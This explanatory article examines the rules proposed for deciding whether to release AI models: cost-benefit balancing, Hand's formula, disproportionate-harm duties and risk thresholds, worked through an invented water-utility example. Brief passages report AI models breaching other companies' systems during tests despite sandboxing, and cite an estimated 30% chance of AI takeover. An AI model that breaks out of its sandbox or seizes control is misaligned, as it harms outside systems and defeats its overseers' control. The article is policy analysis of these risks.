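# Harm thresholds and cost-benefit balancing in decisions to release AI models

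## The release decision and the rules proposed for it

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model available, to whom, and under what safeguards. The choice matters most for general-purpose models, because one such model can write software, explain laboratory methods and operate a computer, and the skill that helps a company find flaws in its own network also helps an intruder. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger to the public from the most advanced systems could stem from a small number of such decisions, and that a company that goes ahead with a release necessarily accepts some risk.

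People disagree about which rule should govern the decision to release a model. Some would weigh all expected benefits against all expected harms. Others hold that a developer may not impose certain harms on outsiders, however large the benefits elsewhere. They express this limit either as a duty to the people exposed or as a numerical threshold.

### The options, and which of them a developer can reverse

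*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release methods on a six-level scale, from fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use, to fully open ones, whose components are all public. The four options on that scale most relevant to harm are internal use, limited access, public access through an interface, and downloadable weights.

Internal use, or internal deployment, means only the developer's organisation can use the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that these models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Staff may work with "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs.

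Using a model only inside the company can count as a release because it can still harm people outside. In 2026 AI models breached other companies' systems during tests, and after one such breach, involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. A company can also use its best model internally to build the successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

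Keeping a model in-house therefore has its own consequences. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to reserve their most capable models for internal work or narrow purposes such as mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an Axios story. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that internal use does not guarantee safety either.

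Under limited access, a developer gives a model only to chosen outsiders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits software flaws, only to vetted security customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*). Google also withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public when it announced the model in September (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Limited access can also be a step towards wider release. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases.

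With public access through an interface, anyone may use the model, but it stays on the developer's servers. People reach it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious activity, limit the number of requests and cut off a customer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with hosted access for a few selected deployers because the developer can update or shut down every instance if a problem appears.

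A developer loses control of a model once people can download its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, treats such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. That person can also train away the safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

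Releasing a model's weights also has considerable benefits. Groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language, run it on their own machines to keep sensitive data on site, or inspect it for faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists among its research priorities pre-release tests for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

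Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, whereas a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. An estimate of harm has to account for this, because fewer potential attackers can use a model that is expensive to run.

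Withdrawing access to a hosted model stops future use, but it does not recover stolen data or take back working code that an attacker already has. A hosted model's weights can also leak. Stability AI began the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion with hosted access, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Still, the difference between hosted and downloadable models matters for every release rule, because a developer that finds it has underestimated a risk can restrict a hosted model but can do little about copies already downloaded.

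### Risk, and the people who bear it

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as do Koessler and colleagues. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths then equals ten expected deaths, the same as a certainty of ten deaths.

Many people would regard those two prospects as different. Safety regulators distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person is killed or injured, from societal risk, the chance that one event harms many people at once. For fatalities, regulators more often set a separate probability limit for each of several death tolls than a single limit on probability multiplied by the number of deaths. Engineers plot such limits as a curve, with the number of deaths on one axis and their frequency on the other.

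A figure for risk does not show who bears it. Users benefit from a model and can choose not to use it. Third parties are people the model affects who do not make it, buy it or agree to its use, and they may have neither the benefit nor the choice. Solaiman and colleagues include them among the stakeholders in a release, as members of society whom a system's outputs affect. Koessler and colleagues note that consent is one of the accepted grounds for calling a risk acceptable, but third parties, by definition, have not consented.

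Developers tend to leave non-users' losses out of their accounts. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. A profitable release may therefore be bad for society. The reverse is also possible, since non-users can benefit from a medicine that someone else developed with the model's help.

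The distinction between users and third parties is not always clear in practice. An employee whose firm adopts a chatbot has little choice about using it, and a user of a model may also drink water from a utility that someone attacks with that model. A person is best described as a third party to a particular harm. Third parties who share an exposure, such as the customers of one water utility, form a class.

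### Three rules

Balancing, or cost-benefit analysis, permits a release when its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms, regardless of who receives them. The disproportionate-harm duty forbids a developer from imposing harm on any class of people that is out of proportion to a stated comparison, even when total benefits exceed total harms. A risk threshold forbids release, or requires further safeguards, once the probability and severity of harm to others pass a stated level.

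Each rule requires different information from the developer. Balancing requires an estimate of every significant benefit and harm in a common unit, usually money, but not knowledge of who gains and who loses. The disproportionate-harm duty does require that knowledge, along with a choice of what to compare the harm with. This could be the benefit to the same class or the cost of preventing the harm, and the choice can change the verdict. A risk threshold requires a risk estimate and a limit to compare it with, but no estimate of benefits. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

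The rules overlap in practice. Whoever sets a risk threshold may decide how much risk to accept by weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the principle of utility, because they concern outcomes and general welfare, but that they can be designed to account for fairness. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Many industries also combine a fixed ceiling on risk with a cost test. Below the ceiling, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until a further one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents.

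### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A harm threshold is any rule that forbids release or requires safeguards once harm or risk to others reaches a stated level. Much of the debate about AI uses thresholds in other units as proxies for risk, because they are easier to measure.

| Threshold | Stated in | Illustration | Role that Koessler and colleagues propose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
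| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | The chance of a cyberattack that causes a given loss may rise by no more than a given amount | Help to set capability thresholds; inform decisions | Risk estimates are unreliable |
| Capability | What the model can do | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Trigger further safeguards | Harm also depends on attackers and on society's defences |
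| Compute | Calculations used in training | The EU AI Act's line of 10^25 floating-point operations | Pick out models for closer scrutiny | Computing power is a very imperfect sign of danger |

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists to rate their agreement with up to 98 statements. The specialists disagreed about the purpose of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that nobody should use them alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask about this directly, and they concede that the survey's framing may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

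The term "capability threshold" is more confusing because people use it in two ways. It can mean an ability at which a developer must add safeguards, or that ability together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. Some writers reserve "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, uses a separate term for each step. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further protection. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer may train or deploy the model with protections in place.

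A developer that discovers its model can help with a weapon knows it has to do something, but it still has to decide how much remaining danger to other people is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a harm was possible and paid less attention to how likely it was. Every capability threshold depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, even if nobody has written it down, and that judgement has to come from one of the three rules or a mixture of them.

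### An invented example

A small worked example lets readers compare the rules on equal terms. All its figures are invented.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Users | 50 million |
| Benefit to each user | $20 a year ($1 billion in total) |
| Third parties at risk | 20,000 non-users, all served by one vulnerable utility |
| Added risk of death for each of them | 1 in 1,000 a year (20 expected deaths a year) |
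| Cost of a safeguard | $300 million a year |
| Effect of the safeguard | Removes 95% of the added risk |
| Value of a statistical life | $13 million |

Criminals might use the model to find a flaw in the control software of a water company that can't afford security staff. The safeguard might be a system that monitors requests and blocks any aimed at essential services. It reduces each customer's added risk to 1 in 20,000 a year, leaving one expected death a year. The developer can release the model without the safeguard, release it with the safeguard, or withhold it.

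The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 1,000 people would pay $13,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

This simplified example assumes that the developer knows all the figures, which no developer does. It also assumes that no rival model would give the criminals the same help, because the 1-in-1,000 figure is a marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what would exist without it. Finally, it assumes that the model is hosted, since people who had downloaded the weights could remove the safeguard and the 95% reduction would no longer hold.

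The example deliberately leaves open how the twenty expected deaths a year would occur. About twenty customers could die every year in separate incidents, or nothing could happen in most years, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single disaster that kills all 20,000. Each customer's individual risk is the same in both cases, and a calculation based on expected deaths gives the same result for both, but the societal risk is very different.

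## The case for weighing all benefits and harms

Defenders of balancing argue that withholding a model also causes harm, because the people it would have helped go without. Governments face the same problem with roads and vaccines, and they usually approve them if they expect the gains to exceed the losses. AI developers have described similar balancing. Koessler and colleagues quote a 2018 Google pledge to proceed with a risky AI application only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 safety framework also weighs the two.

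### Adding up gains and losses

One possible test for any decision is whether it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Almost no release of a general-purpose model would pass. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A decision passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the losers anything.

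To apply the test, an analyst needs a common unit for convenience, income and deaths. Analysts usually convert deaths to money using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from surveys or from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The water company example uses a value of $13 million, so the customers would need $13,000 each in compensation, or $260 million in total. The model's 50 million users could raise that sum by giving up $5.20 each, which would leave each of them $14.80 of the $20 benefit.

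| Option | Benefit to users | Cost of safeguard | Expected deaths | Value of those deaths | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the safeguard | $1,000 million | $0 | 20 | $260 million | $740 million |
| Release with the safeguard | $1,000 million | $300 million | 1 | $13 million | $687 million |

Under balancing, the developer should therefore release the model without the safeguard. The safeguard would prevent 19 expected deaths at a cost of about $15.8 million each, which is more than the $13 million the analyst uses as the value of a statistical life. If the analyst used a value above $15.8 million, balancing would favor installing the safeguard.

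### Learned Hand's test for a precaution

Judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether somebody was negligent. In January 1944, a line of barges broke away from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted their moorings. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak, so it sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

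Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that the attendant must be able to go ashore at times. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and did not decide whether anyone had to be there at night. As a result, the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

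In the water company example, the safeguard imposes a burden of $300 million to prevent an expected loss of $247 million (19 deaths at $13 million each), so the developer does not owe it under the Hand formula. The developer also does not owe it to the customers to withhold the model, since that would sacrifice $1 billion to prevent a loss of $260 million.

The formula can still require a developer to spend heavily on safety. Suppose a simpler filter cost $50 million and halved the risk. It would prevent ten expected deaths, a benefit valued at $130 million, so the developer would have to install it. The order in which safeguards are compared also matters. Once the filter is in place, the $300 million safeguard prevents only nine further expected deaths, a benefit valued at $117 million, which falls even further short of its cost than before.

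*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care towards people they foreseeably put at risk, although courts also consider industry practice and safety statutes.

### What people lose when a developer withholds a model

The losses from withholding a model are easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims. A patient might die of a disease for which researchers would have found a drug with the model's help, without ever knowing that the model existed. Economists call such forgone benefits opportunity costs. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) makes them the basis of its case against many of the AI bills that US states and cities have proposed.

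In the example, withholding the model costs users $1 billion a year, which a balancer counts as being as bad as 77 deaths. Suppose the benefit were instead a treatment that saved 77 patients a year. Withholding the model would protect the 20 customers who would otherwise die, but 57 more people would die overall than if the developer had released it. A balancer would add that the patients did not consent to the developer's decision either.

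The claimed benefits of downloadable models go beyond what users receive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes safety and academic research, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that without open models near the frontier, users and businesses will depend on paid services from a handful of firms. These benefits are real but hard to quantify, and anyone who leaves them out when weighing benefits against harms will withhold models too often.

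Withholding a model can also weaken defences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer whose system is useful to both attackers and defenders. Restricting access delays only people who cannot get a comparable system elsewhere. A state agency or a criminal group may steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may be unable to do either. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found one, compared with 50% for a defender. Immediate release therefore adds more to the defender's expected capability than to the attacker's, provided that the model is equally useful to both.

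That advantage alone does not show which policy is best, because amateurs who could never have found a substitute gain almost the whole capability from an open release. Commey therefore compares four policies on total welfare, which accounts for misuse by amateurs and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before releasing its weights with safeguards. Immediate release of the weights with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent restriction and then release with minimal restrictions.

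The ranking changes with the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of cases, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. They depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

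*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a game between a defender and an attacker. For each step in a series of models from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, giving the newer model to the defender first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. Defender-first access had the clearest advantage at the step to Mythos, which brought the largest jump in offensive ability. Both analyses fully count the harm of withholding, yet neither generally favours immediate release to everyone. A developer that compares only "release" with "withhold" may therefore miss the option with the greatest net benefit, such as giving defenders access first.

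### One scale for every harm

Balancers also argue that a single scale is fair, because it gives a death the same weight whatever its cause. Deaths from an attack on a water supply would get far more news coverage than deaths from a delayed treatment. A developer or regulator that gives more weight to the first kind of death will tend to protect people whose deaths would attract attention at the expense of others.

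A single scale also shows where money saves the most lives. The $300 million safeguard prevents 19 deaths. If hospitals could prevent one death for every $3 million, they could prevent 100 deaths with the same money. A rule that required the safeguard regardless of cost would then lead to 81 more deaths than spending the money on hospitals.

This argument applies better to a government, which can move money between water security and hospitals, than to a developer. A company that saves $300 million by omitting a safeguard will probably keep the money or cut its prices. The comparison with hospitals therefore supports taxing the company and spending the proceeds well, but by itself it does little to justify omitting the safeguard.

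### Sunstein's case against worst-case rules

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long defended cost-benefit analysis against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers the hardest case for cost-benefit analysis, in which regulators can describe a technology's possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He gives AI as a possible example. In such a case, many people are drawn to the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

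The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the appeal of maximin with two gambles. In the first you receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second gamble. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin under three conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains forgone, and the rejected option has outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

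Sunstein's main reply is that if regulators eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, people would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A rule that asks people to give up almost nothing to avoid a possible disaster is sensible but trivial, he argues, and disputes about real technologies rarely involve so small a sacrifice. He also imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other serious hazards, some with a 90% chance of occurring, all of them expensive to eliminate. If that society followed maximin, it might spend everything on a single possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that were very likely to happen.

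Writers have recommended maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but Sunstein finds both examples "badly out of date". Strict regulation of modified crops might have deprived people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of nutrition.

The historical argument is limited because two technologies that turned out better than their critics feared do not show how often such fears are justified, and someone could cite asbestos or leaded petrol in reply. The examples also count against rules that ignore benefits altogether, but a numerical limit on risk might have allowed both technologies. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) treats blocking a good technology and allowing a harmful one as errors that both cause losses. On his account, moderate versions of precaution and of its opposite,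 the innovation principle, are compatible because both require regulators to count both kinds of loss.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises a more basic difficulty, that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty and struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. Sunstein thinks rough balancing is often still possible. If a technology will cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a regulator can see that a ban would be a mistake without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall. Or suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a society that can easily absorb the loss should probably take the chance.

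Sunstein accepts that this method fails when the ranges overlap widely. If both the costs and the benefits could range from zero to $900 billion, or could include human extinction, knowing the ranges does not settle the choice. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He is therefore much more cautious than the phrase "weigh costs and benefits" suggests, and he asks regulators to examine what each precaution would give up.

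### Balancing the release of a dangerous open model

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied this kind of reasoning to whether it would be bad for a company to publish the weights of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

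Greenblatt's estimate begins with pandemics. He puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, so adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic means 30,000 expected deaths a year. He thinks that open models at this level would add somewhat more than that, and that an early attack might inspire others. With a lot of uncertainty, he arrives at about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than in a world where such models are available only through hosted services with good safeguards.

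Greenblatt then values each life at between $1 million and $10 million, which gives an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with hosted access alone. He doubts that it would, so he concludes that an open release does more harm than good on these direct effects.

Greenblatt reaches a different answer when he includes the effect on later, more powerful systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let outside researchers retrain and inspect models, which may help them make later systems safer. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from weapons.

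An expected toll of a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion deaths, so a release that cut it by one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths. Greenblatt does not estimate the size of the cut. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest open models, in which case the benefit might be close to zero. The result therefore depends on an unquantified judgement about the benefit, even though the figures for the harm are carefully argued.

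Greenblatt did not endorse such a release. He described it as a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thought a company that made the decision without an impartial third party would be acting aggressively. He also recommended precautions that would easily justify their cost, including filtering virology out of the training data and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He expected open release to do more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and operate independently. Other economists, including Charles Jones, have extended the method to extinction. Gilson (2026) describes Jones's estimates of how much to spend on preventing it.

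### Compensation that nobody pays

The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. In the example, the users keep their $1 billion and the water company's customers receive nothing. A customer can reasonably ask why compensation they never receive should justify putting them at risk.

The most direct reply is for the developer to make the payment. For $260 million a year, it could give each customer $13,000, which by their own valuation would leave them no worse off. The safeguard costs $15,000 per customer, but each customer values its protection at $12,350, so a customer offered the choice would take the $15,000 instead.

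This reply has two practical weaknesses. The developer has to know in advance which utility is at risk, and usually will not. People also tend to demand more for accepting a risk than they would pay to avoid it. If each customer wanted more than about $15,800 to accept the full risk, instead of $13,000, the safeguard would be the better choice.

Balancers also reply that everyone gains from the method over time, because people who lose from one decision will gain from the next. This is plausible when losses fall on different people each time. However, a water company that cannot afford security staff will be vulnerable to the next model too, and its customers will lose again. Even if those customers became users, each would gain $20 a year from a release that imposed a risk they valued at $13,000, so they would need the benefits of 650 such releases to make up for the risk from one.

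Many economists would leave the matter to taxes and welfare payments, which can help poor people without distorting decisions about safety. That works only if a government makes those transfers. A model's users may live all over the world, and the government of the town with the vulnerable utility cannot tax most of them.

### Willingness to pay and distributional weights

People with little money cannot pay much for safety. If the water company's customers were half as rich as the model's users and willing to pay half as much, an analyst who measured willingness to pay in each town separately would value a statistical life among the customers at $6.5 million. The estimated harm of releasing the model without the safeguard would fall to $130 million, and the net gain would rise to $870 million. The release would look better because the people who died were poor, even though the number of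 deaths would be the same.

US agencies generally avoid this result by using one average value for everyone, as the example does. A more thorough repair is to apply distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by a number that is larger for poorer people. The reasoning is that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. A common formula is:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

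The exponent η describes how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If η is 1, a person with half the reference income has a weight of 2. With the users' income as the reference, the customers' $6.5 million becomes $13 million again, and balancing still favours release without the safeguard. If η is 2, the customers' weight is 4, each death counts as $26 million, and the developer should install the safeguard. The two options tie when η is about 1.28. Many published estimates lie between 1 and 2, so experts who agree on every fact about the model could still disagree about the safeguard.

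The table applies a weight to the customers' losses, valued at $13 million per death, but not to the users' benefits or the cost of the safeguard.

| Weight on customers' losses | Net gain without the safeguard | Net gain with the safeguard | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $740 million | $687 million | Release without it |
| 1.5 | $610 million | $680.5 million | Release with it |
| 4 | −$40 million | $648 million | Release with it |

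Above a weight of about 1.21, releasing the model with the safeguard is better than releasing it without. Above 3.85, withholding the model is also better than releasing it without the safeguard. Withholding is better than releasing with the safeguard only if the weight exceeds 53. In this example, a modest concern for the customers is enough to require the safeguard, but it would take an extreme concern to justify stopping the release.

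Weights based on income do not help customers who are as rich as the users. Their weight is 1, so the developer may still expose them to a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death to give 50 million other people a $20 benefit each. Someone weighing benefits and harms could give these customers a higher weight because the risk is concentrated on them or because they never agreed to it. But the size of that weight would depend on a judgement about what people may impose on one another, which nobody can derive from incomes or willingness to pay.

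## The case for a duty not to harm any group disproportionately

Philosophers in the social contract tradition start from what people may impose on one another, and many of them reject adding up gains and losses across different people. On their view, no group should have to lose lives or health so that others can make lesser gains. A developer with a duty not to harm any group disproportionately would have to justify a release to the people it endangers, however much everyone else stood to gain.

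### The separateness of persons

Someone who has a tooth pulled accepts pain today for comfort next week. We can reasonably subtract the pain from the comfort because the same person gets both. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total well-being, reason about a whole society as if it were one such person, and so do not "take seriously the distinction between persons". In the water company example, nobody receives the net gain of $740 million, because fifty million people get $20 each and about twenty other people die.

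The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* applies the same objection to risk. For anyone who simply maximises expected benefit, taking a serious risk yourself is morally no different from imposing it on someone else for the same purpose.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) replaces adding up costs and benefits with a test called contractualism, under which an action is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so the minor complaints of a million people cannot be combined to outweigh one person's grave complaint.

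The legal scholar Gregory Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, adapts one of Scanlon's examples. Equipment has fallen on a television technician during a broadcast of *Baywatch* to a billion people, and rescuers can save her life only by interrupting the programme for thirty minutes. If each viewer would pay two cents to avoid the interruption, the audience would pay $20 million, more than the $13 million value of a statistical life. Under a strict cost-benefit analysis, the rescuers would let her die, an outcome that Keating calls "morally grotesque". With a large enough audience, the total would exceed any finite value placed on her life, so the problem remains even if a balancer objects that the value of a statistical life applies to small risks, not to a trapped person.

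Keating allows people to trade harms against benefits when both affect lives in similarly serious ways, so he does not treat life as infinitely valuable. If we had to choose between quadriplegia for some people and death for others, he thinks we should consider how many people are in each group. The duty would therefore permit some releases that lead to deaths. Suppose again that the model leads to a treatment that saves 77 patients a year. The patients' complaints against withholding the model are as serious as the customers' complaints against releasing it, so the number of people on each side matters. The developer would still owe the customers the safeguard if many people could each bear a small part of its burden.

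This approach depends on how urgently people need something, which may differ greatly from how much they would pay for it. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, puts avoiding injury first because serious physical harm damages abilities that people need for almost any plan, while most benefits help only with particular plans. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to an elite tennis player but of little use to a law professor.

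The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives people at risk even stronger initial protection. He holds that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the exposed person.

### Four meanings of "disproportionate"

The duty requires comparing the harm with something, and Hansson's condition suggests the benefit to the same class. The water company's customers receive nothing from the model, yet each bears a risk that they value at $13,000 a year without the safeguard and $650 a year with it. In either case, the developer may not release the model unless it gives them something in return. With the safeguard, $13 million a year would be enough to compensate all 20,000 customers. However, the developer could also satisfy this comparison by compensating them fully without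 the safeguard, which would leave the danger unchanged.

Another option is to compare the harm with what other classes bear. The crudest version demands equal risk, which a developer could meet by endangering everybody equally. In Keating's better version, a practice that puts one class in particular danger is fair only if nobody could have reduced that danger without imposing a greater disadvantage on a comparable class. The safeguard would cost each user $6 a year and spare each customer nearly all of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death. No user could claim that losing $6 is the greater disadvantage, so the developer must install the safeguard. The same reasoning might then rule out the release altogether, because withholding the model would cost each user the remaining $14 and remove a risk that each customer values at $650.

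A duty could also compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it. If a developer had to act only when a precaution cost less than the harm it prevented, the duty would be the same as Hand's formula, which does not require the safeguard. A separate duty has to demand more. ALARP can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. In the example, any rule that multiplied the harm by more than about 1.21 before comparing it with the cost would require the safeguard.

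Keating defends a different rule about cost, called feasibility, which requires whoever runs a risky activity to remove significant risks until further precautions would threaten the activity's long-run survival. If the model is worth $20 more to each user than its present price, the developer could charge $6 more and keep its users. The safeguard is therefore feasible, and the developer may release the model once the safeguard is in place.

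Finally, a rule can guarantee everyone a minimum level of safety, whatever it costs. A 1996 US law on pesticide residues in food requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and sets an extra margin of safety for infants and children. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act aim to keep the added lifetime risk of cancer below one in a million for the person most exposed to a pollutant. Even with the safeguard, a water customer would face a risk of about 1 in 286 over 70 years, so a limit that strict would forbid the release. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would permit the release, but only with the safeguard.

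| Harm compared with | Release without the safeguard | Release with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The class's own benefit | Forbidden, unless each customer receives $13,000 in value | Forbidden, unless each customer receives $650 in value |
| What other classes would bear | Forbidden | Permitted only if the remaining risk is too small to count |
| Cost of avoiding it, under Hand's formula | Permitted | Permitted but not required |
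| Cost of avoiding it, under feasibility | Forbidden | Permitted |
| A floor of 1 in 10,000 a year | Forbidden | Permitted |
| A floor of one in a million over a lifetime | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Most of these rules require the safeguard, for much the same reason, even though it fails a cost-benefit test because its $300 million cost exceeds the $247 million loss it would prevent. The duty requires comparing individuals rather than totals, and a loss of $6 is trivial beside protection that each customer values at $12,350.

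A feasibility rule can also protect people less than balancing does. Suppose that no safeguard existed and the model were expected to cause 100 deaths a year, valued at $1.3 billion. Balancing would rule out the release because the model's benefits are only $1 billion. A feasibility rule would allow it, since the only way to remove the risk would be to end the service. Keating acknowledges that feasible precaution protects people less than cost-benefit analysis does when an activity is not worth its costs. Anyone who adopts a feasibility rule would therefore also need to set a minimum level of protection.

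In other cases, a feasibility requirement can be very expensive. Suppose a second safeguard would prevent the last expected death for $600 million a year. Users would still keep $2 each, so the service might survive, and the developer would have to install the safeguard if a 1-in-20,000 risk counted as significant. The balancer's point that hospitals could use that money to prevent 200 deaths, at $3 million each, is most persuasive here.

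Keating would choose between a safety floor and feasibility according to how much people need the activity. He thinks strict limits on pesticides are fair in a country with abundant food, because growing more food per acre there is a luxury. Giving up oil refining, however, would be a harm comparable to bearing a significant risk of devastating injury. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, since the same release might help one person draft party invitations and another diagnose a tumour. A developer is likely to cite the diagnosis to justify the release. But it could give hospitals access first, and then the diagnosis would not help justify releasing the model to everyone else.

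### Who belongs to a class

How much the duty protects people depends on how the protected class is defined. Suppose the developer put the 20,000 customers and the 50 million users into a single class "affected by the model". The average member would gain $19.99 a year and face a 1-in-2.5-million risk of death, valued at about $5.20. The release would appear to benefit the class as a whole, although nothing had changed for anyone in the town.

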